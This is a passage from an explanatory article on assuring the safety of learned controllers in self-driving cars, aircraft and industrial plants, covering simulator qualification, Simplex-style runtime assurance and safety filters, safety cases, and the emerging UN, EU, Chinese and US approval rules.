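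Developers of self-driving cars are nevertheless attracted to world models because the models may let them simulate rare conditions without waiting for them or driving in them. For example, a model may be able to use a recording of a street on a dry summer day to generate the same street covered in snow or flooded. Waymo has announced a world model that generates data for several sensors and lets engineers control the scene. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite it as a reason to test whether such models stay accurate from new viewpoints, make other road users react plausibly, remain consistent over time and produce data that agree across sensors.

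The case for using the model is strongest when engineers use it to look for failures. If a car drives into a generated flood, they can investigate the cause and try to reproduce the failure on a test track. A false alarm wastes their time but does not endanger anyone.

A pass in the generated flood is much weaker evidence. A model trained on few floods may make the water too shallow or the spray too thin, or leave out a fire hose lying across the road because streets in its training data rarely contain one. The car then passes because the danger is missing. To check for such errors, engineers need recordings of real floods that the model has not trained on, but they used the model because such recordings are scarce. The survey that describes OmniDreams adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may give misleading results for a new one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits an error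 in the model.

### ISO/PAS 34506

In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, which Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. (PAS means "publicly available specification", a kind of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) It gives manufacturers, test organisations and approval authorities a common method, with qualification at three levels:

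- the performance of the simulation environment
- the process by which its makers developed it
- the way its users apply it

Each level covers a weakness in the others. Good performance in a set of comparisons shows little about conditions outside that set, so it also matters how the developers built and checked the models. Even a carefully built simulator gives unreliable results if a team qualifies it for braking on dry roads and then uses it to test driving on ice.

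The research behind the standard compared verdicts as well as signals, at least in outline. In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* (2022), Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues selected safety metrics and developed a way to measure how well virtual test outcomes represent real ones. They organised the comparison by operational design domain and test objective, and checked it with track tests at a Canadian government site. Benoit Anctil and Siddartha Khastgir later led the work on the standard.

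Qualification can support an application under the UN's new rules for automated vehicles, which require credible test environments, but it does not replace their requirements, and the approval authority still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. A month before the standard appeared, Lambertenghi and colleagues listed three unanswered research questions: which physical comparisons are sufficient for a particular claim, how far the results extend beyond the conditions compared, and how the remaining uncertainty should affect approval. Learned simulators make all three harder to answer. Daniel Quirke of the self-driving company Wayve, which contributed to the standard, hopes the standard will develop to cover "the latest advances in simulation methods".

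The assessor's judgement matters most for rare failures. A simulator that matches the results of all 300 representative track tests could still be wrong about the outcome of up to one run in a hundred. That may be good enough for choosing which scenarios to repeat on a track, but it is far too uncertain to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

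## Guarding the system while it runs

If engineers cannot show that a learned controller fails rarely enough, they can limit the consequences when it fails. Runtime assurance does this with a monitor and a trusted fallback controller, which are usually much easier to verify than the learned controller.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while a system was running. It has four parts:

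- a learned controller, or any other controller that nobody has fully verified
- a fallback controller, simple enough to verify
- a monitor that checks how close the system is to danger
- a switching rule that determines when the fallback takes over and when it gives control back

The monitor cannot simply check whether the system is safe at this moment. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. Engineers therefore need a smaller set of states, S, and must prove two things about it:

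1. S contains no unsafe state, and from any state in S the fallback keeps the system in S.
2. The monitor lets a learned command through only if the next state will also be in S.

If the system starts in S, it stays there, because at each step either the learned command leads to another state in S or the fallback takes over and keeps the system in S. The proof does not depend on the network, so it holds for a network of any size, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

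The monitor can check a state against a set of states computed in advance, or it can simulate the fallback from the predicted next state and check whether the system reaches safety. The first method needs little onboard computation, but the set is hard to compute for complex systems. The second suits complex systems better but depends on an accurate prediction of the whole manoeuvre.

### A braking rule on dry road and on ice

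Suppose the fallback is to brake to a stop before an obstacle. A car with speed v, deceleration a and delay t needs the distance

v·t + v²/(2a)

The delay covers the wait for the next check, the computation and the response of the brakes. At 20 metres per second, with half a second of delay, the distances are:

- dry road, 5 metres per second squared: 10 + 40 = 50 metres
- ice, 1.5 metres per second squared: 10 + 133 = 143 metres

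These figures assume that the car holds its speed during the delay. If the network could be accelerating the car at 3 metres per second squared during that time, the dry-road distance rises to about 57 metres.

On ice, a monitor with the dry-road rule still switches to the fallback 50 metres from the obstacle. The car travels 10 metres before the brakes act, slows over the remaining 40, and hits the obstacle at nearly 17 metres per second. The monitor and the fallback both work as designed, but the proof assumes more grip than the icy road has.

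The monitor therefore needs the friction as well as the distance and speed, since always assuming ice would require impractically large gaps. Friction is difficult to estimate because a tyre's limit can be measured only when the tyre begins to slip, and the road under the wheels may be dry when the ice starts 30 metres ahead. Temperature and weather reports can justify a cautious estimate, so the car can slow down in advance. With 50 metres of clear road, the ice rule permits a speed of about 11.5 metres per second.

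### Wheel slip on a delivery robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch with a small delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering to imitate a fault. The monitor predicted the robot's state one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead and switched if no fallback could guarantee recovery from that state.

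In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The researchers then used a more detailed simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise. They tried two fallback controllers with three settings each, and made ten runs per combination:

| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Largest deviation, across the six combinations |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 1.84–3.28 metres |
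| 0.1 seconds | 1.43–1.69 metres |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.02–1.22 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.67–0.81 metres |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.40–0.47 metres |

Predicting half a second ahead restored the 1-metre limit. Predicting further ahead kept the robot closer to its path but took control away from the main controller earlier than necessary. The researchers found the half-second value by experiment, so the original proof does not cover it.

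The monitor was fast enough to run on a small computer. Its slowest check took 4.13 of the 50 milliseconds available because the researchers had computed the safe sets beforehand, which took about 100 minutes per fallback controller.

### Shields and barrier-function filters

A shield blocks individual actions instead of replacing the controller. The car-following theorem of Prebet and colleagues provides a rule that a shield could enforce. Using the distances calculated earlier from that theorem, the shield would block acceleration at a gap of 80 metres but let the car hold its speed or brake. Engineers also use shields when training controllers by reinforcement learning, so that the controller can experiment without crashing.

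Blocking works well when there are only a few possible actions. For continuous commands such as acceleration, a filter can change the command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues write the filter as an optimisation problem that the computer solves at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all commands u the actuators can carry out

subject to aᵢ(x)·u + bᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every safety constraint i

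Here x is the state, u_des is the learned controller's command and u is the command the actuators receive. Each constraint comes from a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. (Barrier certificates, used for offline proofs, have the opposite sign.) A common constraint is that h never falls faster than γ·h per second, for a fixed γ, so the limit tightens as the system approaches the edge.

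For the braking car on a dry road, leaving out the delay, take h = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the obstacle. With γ = 1, the constraint works out as

u ≤ 5h/v − 5

If the car travels at 20 metres per second and the network wants to hold that speed, the filter does the following:

| Distance (metres) | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
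| 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The filter brakes gently at first, whereas a Simplex switch would apply the full 5 at once. But the filter's formula uses the same dry-road deceleration, so it also fails on ice. The optimisation can also fail to produce a command. Jäger and colleagues point out that constraints may conflict, or a solver may take too long when the command enters the equations in a complicated way.

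### Flight tests on the F-16

A simpler way to intervene gradually is to mix the two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use the formula

u = (1 − λ)·u_des + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a positive constant that sets how early the backup begins to take effect. Far from the limit, λ is almost 0 and the pilot has full control. At the limit it is 1, and the aircraft carries out the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The computer obtains h by simulating that turn from the current state, and it does not have to solve an optimisation problem.

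The researchers tested the system, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in September 2024. Guardrails passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits on altitude, position or g-force. The g-force briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded with a delay and overshot the command, neither of which the simplified model accounts for. The model also ignores wind and treats the aircraft as a single point. The tests are good evidence that the method works on a fast, full-size aircraft, but they provide no direct evidence about guarding a neural network, because a human pilot was flying.

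The F-16 fleet has the longest record with runtime assurance. Since 2014, many F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system guards human pilots and contains no neural network. By 2019 it had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft, according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025). *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives a later total of 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

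Hobbs and colleagues report that the ground collision avoidance system was designed to limit false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain to start a pull-up that clears the ground. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers about 300 metres in that time. The requirements rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and the system stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling. A lift door needs the opposite priority, because failing to detect a person can injure someone, while reopening without cause annoys passengers.

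### Separate perception and lost performance

If the monitor and the network share a radar that overstates the distance by 20 metres, the dry-road rule switches when the obstacle is really 30 metres away, and the car hits it at about 14 metres per second.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a guard with its own obstacle detector. The detector applies fixed geometric rules to lidar data, and its designers proved that it finds any obstacle above a minimum height. That minimum increases with distance, which limits how fast the car may drive. The guard does not know where the lanes are, so it may stop for an obstacle beside the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore lets it also use the network's lane detection.

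They tested both versions in the CARLA simulator, with ten runs for each case. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100% | 100% |
| Guard without lane detection | 0% | 10% |
| Guard with lane detection | 0% | 70% |

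The guard without lane detection prevented every collision but stopped the car needlessly in nine of ten runs past the obstacle in the next lane. Lane detection removed most of these false alarms, but the completed routes still took 15 seconds instead of 10.5. In a separate simulator, the guard passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could reroute the car, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle in its own lane.

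Using the network's output creates a new way for the guard to fail. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guard may use lane detection if neither lane nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. It must not use any earlier processing stage on which the network's obstacle detection depends, because one fault there could disable both the guard and the obstacle detection. Their proof does not cover simultaneous failures of lane and obstacle detection, when a guard that uses lane detection can be riskier than one that doesn't. Such failures are plausible because the network computes both from the same camera and lidar data, which heavy spray could degrade. The guarantee also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, and all the CARLA runs took place in clear daylight.

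### Monitoring assumptions and unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also monitor a proof's assumptions while the system runs. Some are easy to check. Li and colleagues describe a proof by Yang that holds as long as no more than k of any m consecutive sensor readings are missing. A simple counter can detect when that condition fails. For the braking rule, a monitor could compare the car's actual deceleration with what the computer commanded.

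Other assumptions force engineers to choose between false alarms and missed detections. The delivery robot's safe set depends on how sharply its path bends, which the monitor estimates from nearby points on the path. Using few points makes the estimate sensitive to noise and causes false alarms, while using many can hide a sharp bend. Jäger and colleagues chose the larger number for their detailed simulations and for the physical robot. A monitor also has to detect a violation early enough, but comparing decelerations detects ice only once the car is braking on it.

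No one can list every assumption behind a network's perception, so engineers also use detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs. Some measure how far an input lies from the training data. Others run an ensemble of separately trained networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Bansal and colleagues note that such uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but provide no firm guarantee. For example, networks trained on the same clear-weather recordings may all give the same wrong answer in fog.

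If a camera takes 10 images a second and the detector wrongly flags only 1% of them, it raises 360 false alarms an hour. An engineer could require three flagged images in a row before raising an alarm, but waiting for the second and third images adds 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres at 20 metres per second, to the stopping distance. The fallback must also work without the camera whose images triggered the alarm.

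### Industrial plants

The same design suits a chemical plant, where the fallback may be emergency cooling or a shutdown. Suppose a network controls the feed to a reactor that must stay below 180 °C. If the temperature can rise by 2 °C a minute and emergency cooling takes three minutes to work, the monitor must switch before the reactor reaches 174 °C. If deposits in the pipes increase the delay to five minutes, switching at 174 °C could let the reactor reach 184 °C. The monitor therefore needs regular measurements of the cooling system's state, which matters here as friction does for the car.

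A second copy of the controller is poor protection because it would make the same mistakes on the same inputs. *GURU* (2026) cites a review by Liu and Ma of digital control systems in nuclear plants, which found that the main threat to several systems at once was a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *GURU* adds that the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

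### Fallbacks that create new dangers

Stopping is a safe fallback only where the vehicle can safely stand still. A car that stops in an emergency lane avoids the obstacle ahead but may block an ambulance, much as stranded robotaxis did during San Francisco's power cut. The braking proof does not rule this out because its specification covers only the obstacle. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight and must circle instead, and closing the feed to a reactor does not end a reaction already releasing heat.

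Engineers can reduce the problem by writing these dangers into the specification and verifying several fallbacks, such as stopping in the lane, pulling into a side street or driving on slowly. Having several fallbacks can also give the main controller more freedom. With two available, the delivery robot's monitor could wait until the robot was an average of 0.44 metres off its path before switching to a fallback, compared with 0.39 or 0.41 metres with only one.

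Separate guards can conflict, however. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a no-fly boundary at the same time. If its system avoids the ground first, the aircraft may cross the boundary. A single guard for both dangers can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

### Rapid switching

Near the switching point, control can pass back and forth between the network and the fallback many times a second. The fallback brakes until the gap is just large enough for the network to resume control, the network accelerates, and the fallback takes over again. This wears out the actuators and is unpleasant for passengers.

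The usual remedy is to make the condition for giving control back stricter than the one for taking it. A car might switch to the fallback at 50 metres and return control to the network only at 60. Auto GCAS similarly holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The drawback is that the fallback keeps control for longer than necessary.

Researchers disagree about whether barrier-function filters avoid rapid switching. Hobbs and colleagues say they do, because their output changes smoothly. Jäger and colleagues say that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly. Sensor noise may explain much of the disagreement, because a command that varies smoothly with the true state can still jump when the measured state does.

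### People who take over too late

Some designs use a person as the fallback. An F-16 training flight over Arizona in May 2016 shows how little time a person may have. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover, but he could not respond. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

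A driver who is awake but reading may also be too slow. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and act, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time. The proof for a Simplex system must therefore show that the automatic fallback can keep the car safe without the driver's help until the driver is ready to act.

People are better suited to decisions that can wait. Once the vehicle is safe, a person can find out what went wrong and decide whether the learned controller may resume. The vehicle must still be able to wait safely if the decision takes a long time.

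## Combining the evidence into a case for approval

By the end of development, a car maker may have a proof about a braking rule, many thousands of simulated runs, a few hundred track tests and a guard that takes over when the network errs. An approval authority has to decide whether, together, these show that the car is safe. The maker sets out its reasoning in a safety case, which divides one claim about the whole system into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and states the assumptions that evidence depends on.

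Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used format, has boxes of different shapes for claims, reasoning steps, evidence and assumptions. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater robot that inspects pipes by sonar, in currents that its developers know only partly. The developers used both Goal Structuring Notation and bowtie diagrams, which place a hazard in the middle, its possible causes on one side and its consequences on the other. They verified the networks that interpret the sonar images, verified some aspects of the closed loop, and used simulation to validate their model.

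### A safety case for the cruise controller

The competition's five-second proof is too short to support a claim about real journeys. A stronger case can start from the distance rule that Prebet and colleagues proved, with a shield that blocks any command the rule forbids. The top claim might be that on motorways, wet or dry, at up to 30 metres per second, the car has no avoidable collision with the vehicle ahead. The evidence in this example is made up:

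| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A car that obeys the distance rule does not hit the vehicle ahead | Machine-checked theorem | The car can always brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder |
| The shield blocks every forbidden command | Proof about the shield's code | The radar's distance error stays below 2 metres |
| The car copes with vehicles that cut in | 100,000 simulated cut-ins without an avoidable collision | Simulated traffic and braking resemble the real thing |
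| The real car behaves like the simulated one | 300 matched track tests | The test tyres and surfaces resemble those in service |
| The maker finds out what the case has missed | Reports of near misses from cars in service | The cars record near misses reliably |

The rows cover some of each other's gaps. The theorem excludes lane changes, so the case also needs the simulated cut-ins. The track tests help show that the simulator is realistic, but they are too few to find rare failures. No row deals with a radar that stops working, so the maker would still have to add a sub-claim about faults.

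### One false assumption behind several results

Suppose the braking figure of 5 came from measurements on new tyres, and the maker used it in the theorem, the shield and the simulator. The track tests also used new tyres. In service, the figure falls to 3 for a car with worn tyres in heavy rain.

Like the dry-road braking rule on ice, the theorem is still correct but does not apply to this car, and the shield brakes too late. Every simulated car has good tyres, and the track tests confirm the simulator's results. Only reports from cars already on the road could reveal the error.

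Combined evidence is much weaker when all of it depends on the same assumption. Suppose three pieces of evidence each have a 1% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all three mislead is one in a million. If all three depend on one assumption that has a 1% chance of being false, the probability is at least one in a hundred. When that assumption is the accuracy of a tyre model, ten brake tests on worn tyres would reduce the risk more than another million simulated runs with the same model, which would barely change it.

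A maker can look for such weaknesses by listing every assumption in the case and marking the ones that appear more than once. In their survey of published guarantees, Li and colleagues counted only assumptions that evidence could show to be false, which is a useful test for this list too. They left out statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably". By the same standard, the cruise controller's case should say "the radar's error stays below 2 metres" rather than "the radar works well".

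Li and colleagues sorted the assumptions into 14 types. Assumptions about the model were the most common. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only from a limited set of starting states. They ask researchers to disclose those starting states, to describe and test the limits of sensing and perception, to be more precise about neural networks, and to report uncertainty in a structured way. They sampled academic papers, so their results don't show how well companies handle assumptions in their own safety cases.

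### ScenicProver

Most safety cases combine their evidence in ordinary prose, which leaves room for faulty reasoning. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that formally checks how the evidence is combined. The tool extends Scenic, a language for describing families of test scenes.

In ScenicProver each component has a contract, which consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G. A run satisfies the contract if G holds or A does not. For the radar, A might be that the car ahead has a certain minimum width, and G that the measured distance is accurate to within a stated error. Engineers can support a contract in three ways:

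- They can run simulations, which give a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds.
- They can write a proof in Lean 4, a language whose checker verifies every step.
- They can assume the contract, with a stated probability, for example because a manufacturer guarantees it.

The tool then combines the contracts. If one holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, if each contract holds with probability at least 99%, both hold with probability at least 98%. This formula is valid even if the two components tend to fail together.

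The first case study is an emergency-braking system with a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy for vehicles that are wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when no rain or snow is falling. The camera system has no guarantee. The software uses the median, or middle, of the three distance readings. If two readings are within the permitted error, the median is too, because it cannot lie outside the range between them. The distance is therefore accurate whenever both guarantees apply, even if the camera's reading is wrong.

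Both guarantees applied in 35% of the scenes, so the tool could spend all its simulations on the other 65%. The second case study, a drone that flies along a wall in wind, works in a similar way. These are the lower bounds on the probability of a safe run after eight hours of testing:

| System | Scenes covered by proof | Testing the whole system | ScenicProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
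| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

The confidence level is 99.8% for the braking system and 99.9% for the drone. The drone's gain is consistent with skipping about half of the simulations. After n runs with no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability at 99.9% confidence is about 6.9/n, so the two figures correspond to about 1,800 and 3,600 runs.

For braking, ScenicProver did better in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours. Skipping a third of the simulations could not save that much time. The whole-system tests probably also recorded sensor errors in scenes where ScenicProver relied on the manufacturers' guarantees. If so, much of the gain comes from trusting those guarantees and disappears if they are wrong.

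Even the better braking result allows about one run in 18 to fail, which no authority would accept for a real car. Both systems are also simplified. For example, the "camera" in the braking study is a formula that adds a little random noise to the true distance. The results apply only to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Their confidence calculation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so a false assumption shared by several tests would make the stated confidence too high.

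The method saves work when software changes. Engineers who retrain the camera network have to repeat the tests of the contracts that depend on it, but they can keep the proof about the median. Proofs are also becoming faster to write. People took a long time to write the braking system's proofs, whereas the AI coding assistant Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes. Lean rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but it does not check whether a contract describes the right requirement.

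### An assurance stack from 14 researchers

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed a similar division of labour for systems that contain large AI models. Their "Foundation Model Assurance Stack" has three pillars, one each for building, testing and formally verifying the system. A layer beneath them protects the system while it runs.

The parts use each other's results. Engineers use failures found in testing to identify errors in a formal contract, and testers use the formal constraints to decide where to look for failures. The tests also help to set the thresholds at which the run-time monitor intervenes. All the parts use the same structured description of the scene, which the large model helps to produce. This description should include its units and how long it is valid.

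A shared description makes it easier to check that the proof, the tests and the monitor all concern the same system. But all three then depend on the description, so if it has no entry for a fire hose on the road, they can all miss the hose. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the description and say that engineers should not treat it as the truth. They report no experiment in which the stack made a system safer.

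### What approval bodies require

None of the main rules makes a mathematical proof compulsory, but a maker can offer one as part of its evidence. This was the position in November 2026:

| Rules | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, road vehicles | Not yet in force | Safety case, process audit, tests, monitoring after release |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26, road vehicles | Established as a template for national rules | The same |
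| EU Regulation 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles | In force since 2022 | Safety documentation, process audit, tests, reporting after release |
| China's GB 44721-2026, road vehicles | Due to apply from July 2027 | Based on the UN template, with more detail |
| US federal rules for automated driving | Voluntary guidance under revision | No binding safety standard specific to automated driving |
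| European guidance and SAE ARP6983/ED-324, aircraft | In development | Controlled process for data, training and verification |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment, with an outside assessor for some learned safety functions |

### The two UN regulations

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle forum voted for both of its texts on automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ in legal force. Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. These countries are likely to include the EU's members, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China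 and Canada.

Regulation 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the member countries on 30 July 2026. Under the formal notice, it will count as adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Connected Automated Driving had expected the new rules to enter into force within about a month.

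Both texts require the maker to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The authority reviews the safety case and audits the maker's safety management system, the procedures it uses to find and control risks. The evidence must include simulation, track tests and road tests, and the maker must keep monitoring its vehicles after release. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). The authority can also demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft template.

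The texts don't specify how to measure a competent and careful driver. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let makers choose or combine approaches, without presuming that any one is better. One maker could use crash statistics and another a computer model of a driver, and the authority would have to decide whether each is good enough.

Work on the details continues. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists papers that governments submitted in autumn 2026:

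- Britain found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching instructions for assessing them. It also suggested possible rules for vehicles that do not get the remote help they expect, which was the problem in San Francisco's power cut.
- Japan raised the difficulty of end-to-end driving networks, whose decisions are hard to trace, reproduce or explain after an accident. It proposes to settle what the problems are before drafting any special requirements.
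- The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the maker's internal processes, without a new approval for each model update. This would speed up improvements, but an authority would then depend on the maker to notice when an update invalidates earlier evidence.

For monitoring after release, the European Commission tested indicators that could reveal danger before a crash. On a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, meaning that it would rank the crash as more dangerous in about 88% of random pairs of one crash and one normal drive. Crashes are so rare that most alarms from such an indicator would still be false.

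### European, Chinese and American road rules

The EU acted before the UN. The European Commission justified its 2022 regulation by arguing that automated driving is too complex to assess with performance requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that their system is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This benchmark is probably easier to meet than the UN's benchmark of a careful driver, because manually driven vehicles include those with drunk or tired drivers.

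Makers can register only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU under this scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. It also added concrete tests. In one, testers place the smallest object that the car must detect at up to eight positions, including behind a curve on a ramp.

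In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that China's corresponding regulation builds on the draft template and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, so no authority approves a design before sale. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement is expected to start bringing the template into national law, in whole or in part, or explain in writing why it cannot. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027. Possible chapters include safety cases, emergency scenes, roadworks and remote assistance. These match failures that robotaxis have already had on American streets, but the guidance would not oblige companies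 to fix them.

### Aircraft and machinery

Aviation authorities concentrate on how developers build the network. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's approach, called learning assurance, developers must show that their data represent the intended operating conditions, that they controlled the training, and that the software on the aircraft reproduces the trained model's behaviour. In November 2025 the agency put its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI out for consultation. ARP6983/ED-324, a standard that a joint European and American committee has been developing, would give developers an agreed process to follow. A good process makes mistakes less likely, but it does not give a failure rate for the finished network.

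The EU Machinery Regulation, which covers robots, requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this includes networks whose weights no longer change. A robot maker may avoid the question by leaving the emergency stop to conventional software, so that the learned part performs no safety function. The regulation would then encourage makers to separate the learned controller from a trusted guard, as runtime assurance does.

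### Arguments for and against safety cases

Supporters of safety cases argue that no fixed test can cover a system in open traffic. The EU can list useful tests for valet parking because a slow car in a car park meets few kinds of situation. For city driving, even the small taxonomy of ten factors has nearly ten million combinations, and a maker could tune its car to pass any published selection of them. A safety case lets the maker choose evidence that suits its design, and it puts the assumptions in writing so that an assessor can challenge them.

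Critics object that the maker writes the case and already knows what it wants to conclude, which is a real danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious hazards. A maker can reduce this bias by paying a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe, but the team needs access to the data and enough independence to report problems.

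The result also depends on the assessor, who may have to judge a theorem, a traffic simulator and a neural network in the same file. ISO/PAS 34506, the new standard for qualifying simulators, should help with the simulator. Because approvals under Regulation 185 are mutually recognised, one authority's mistake can put the same unsafe vehicle on the roads of many countries. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the motoring federation FIA, calls the UN rules a beginning and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

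Fixed tests and safety cases can work together. Under the EU's parking rules, the authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios, while the maker still has to document its safety concept. A similar set of basic tests for city driving could include emergency scenes, roadworks and traffic lights that are out. Failing them would be enough to refuse approval, however persuasive the maker's safety case, though passing them would not show that a car is safe.
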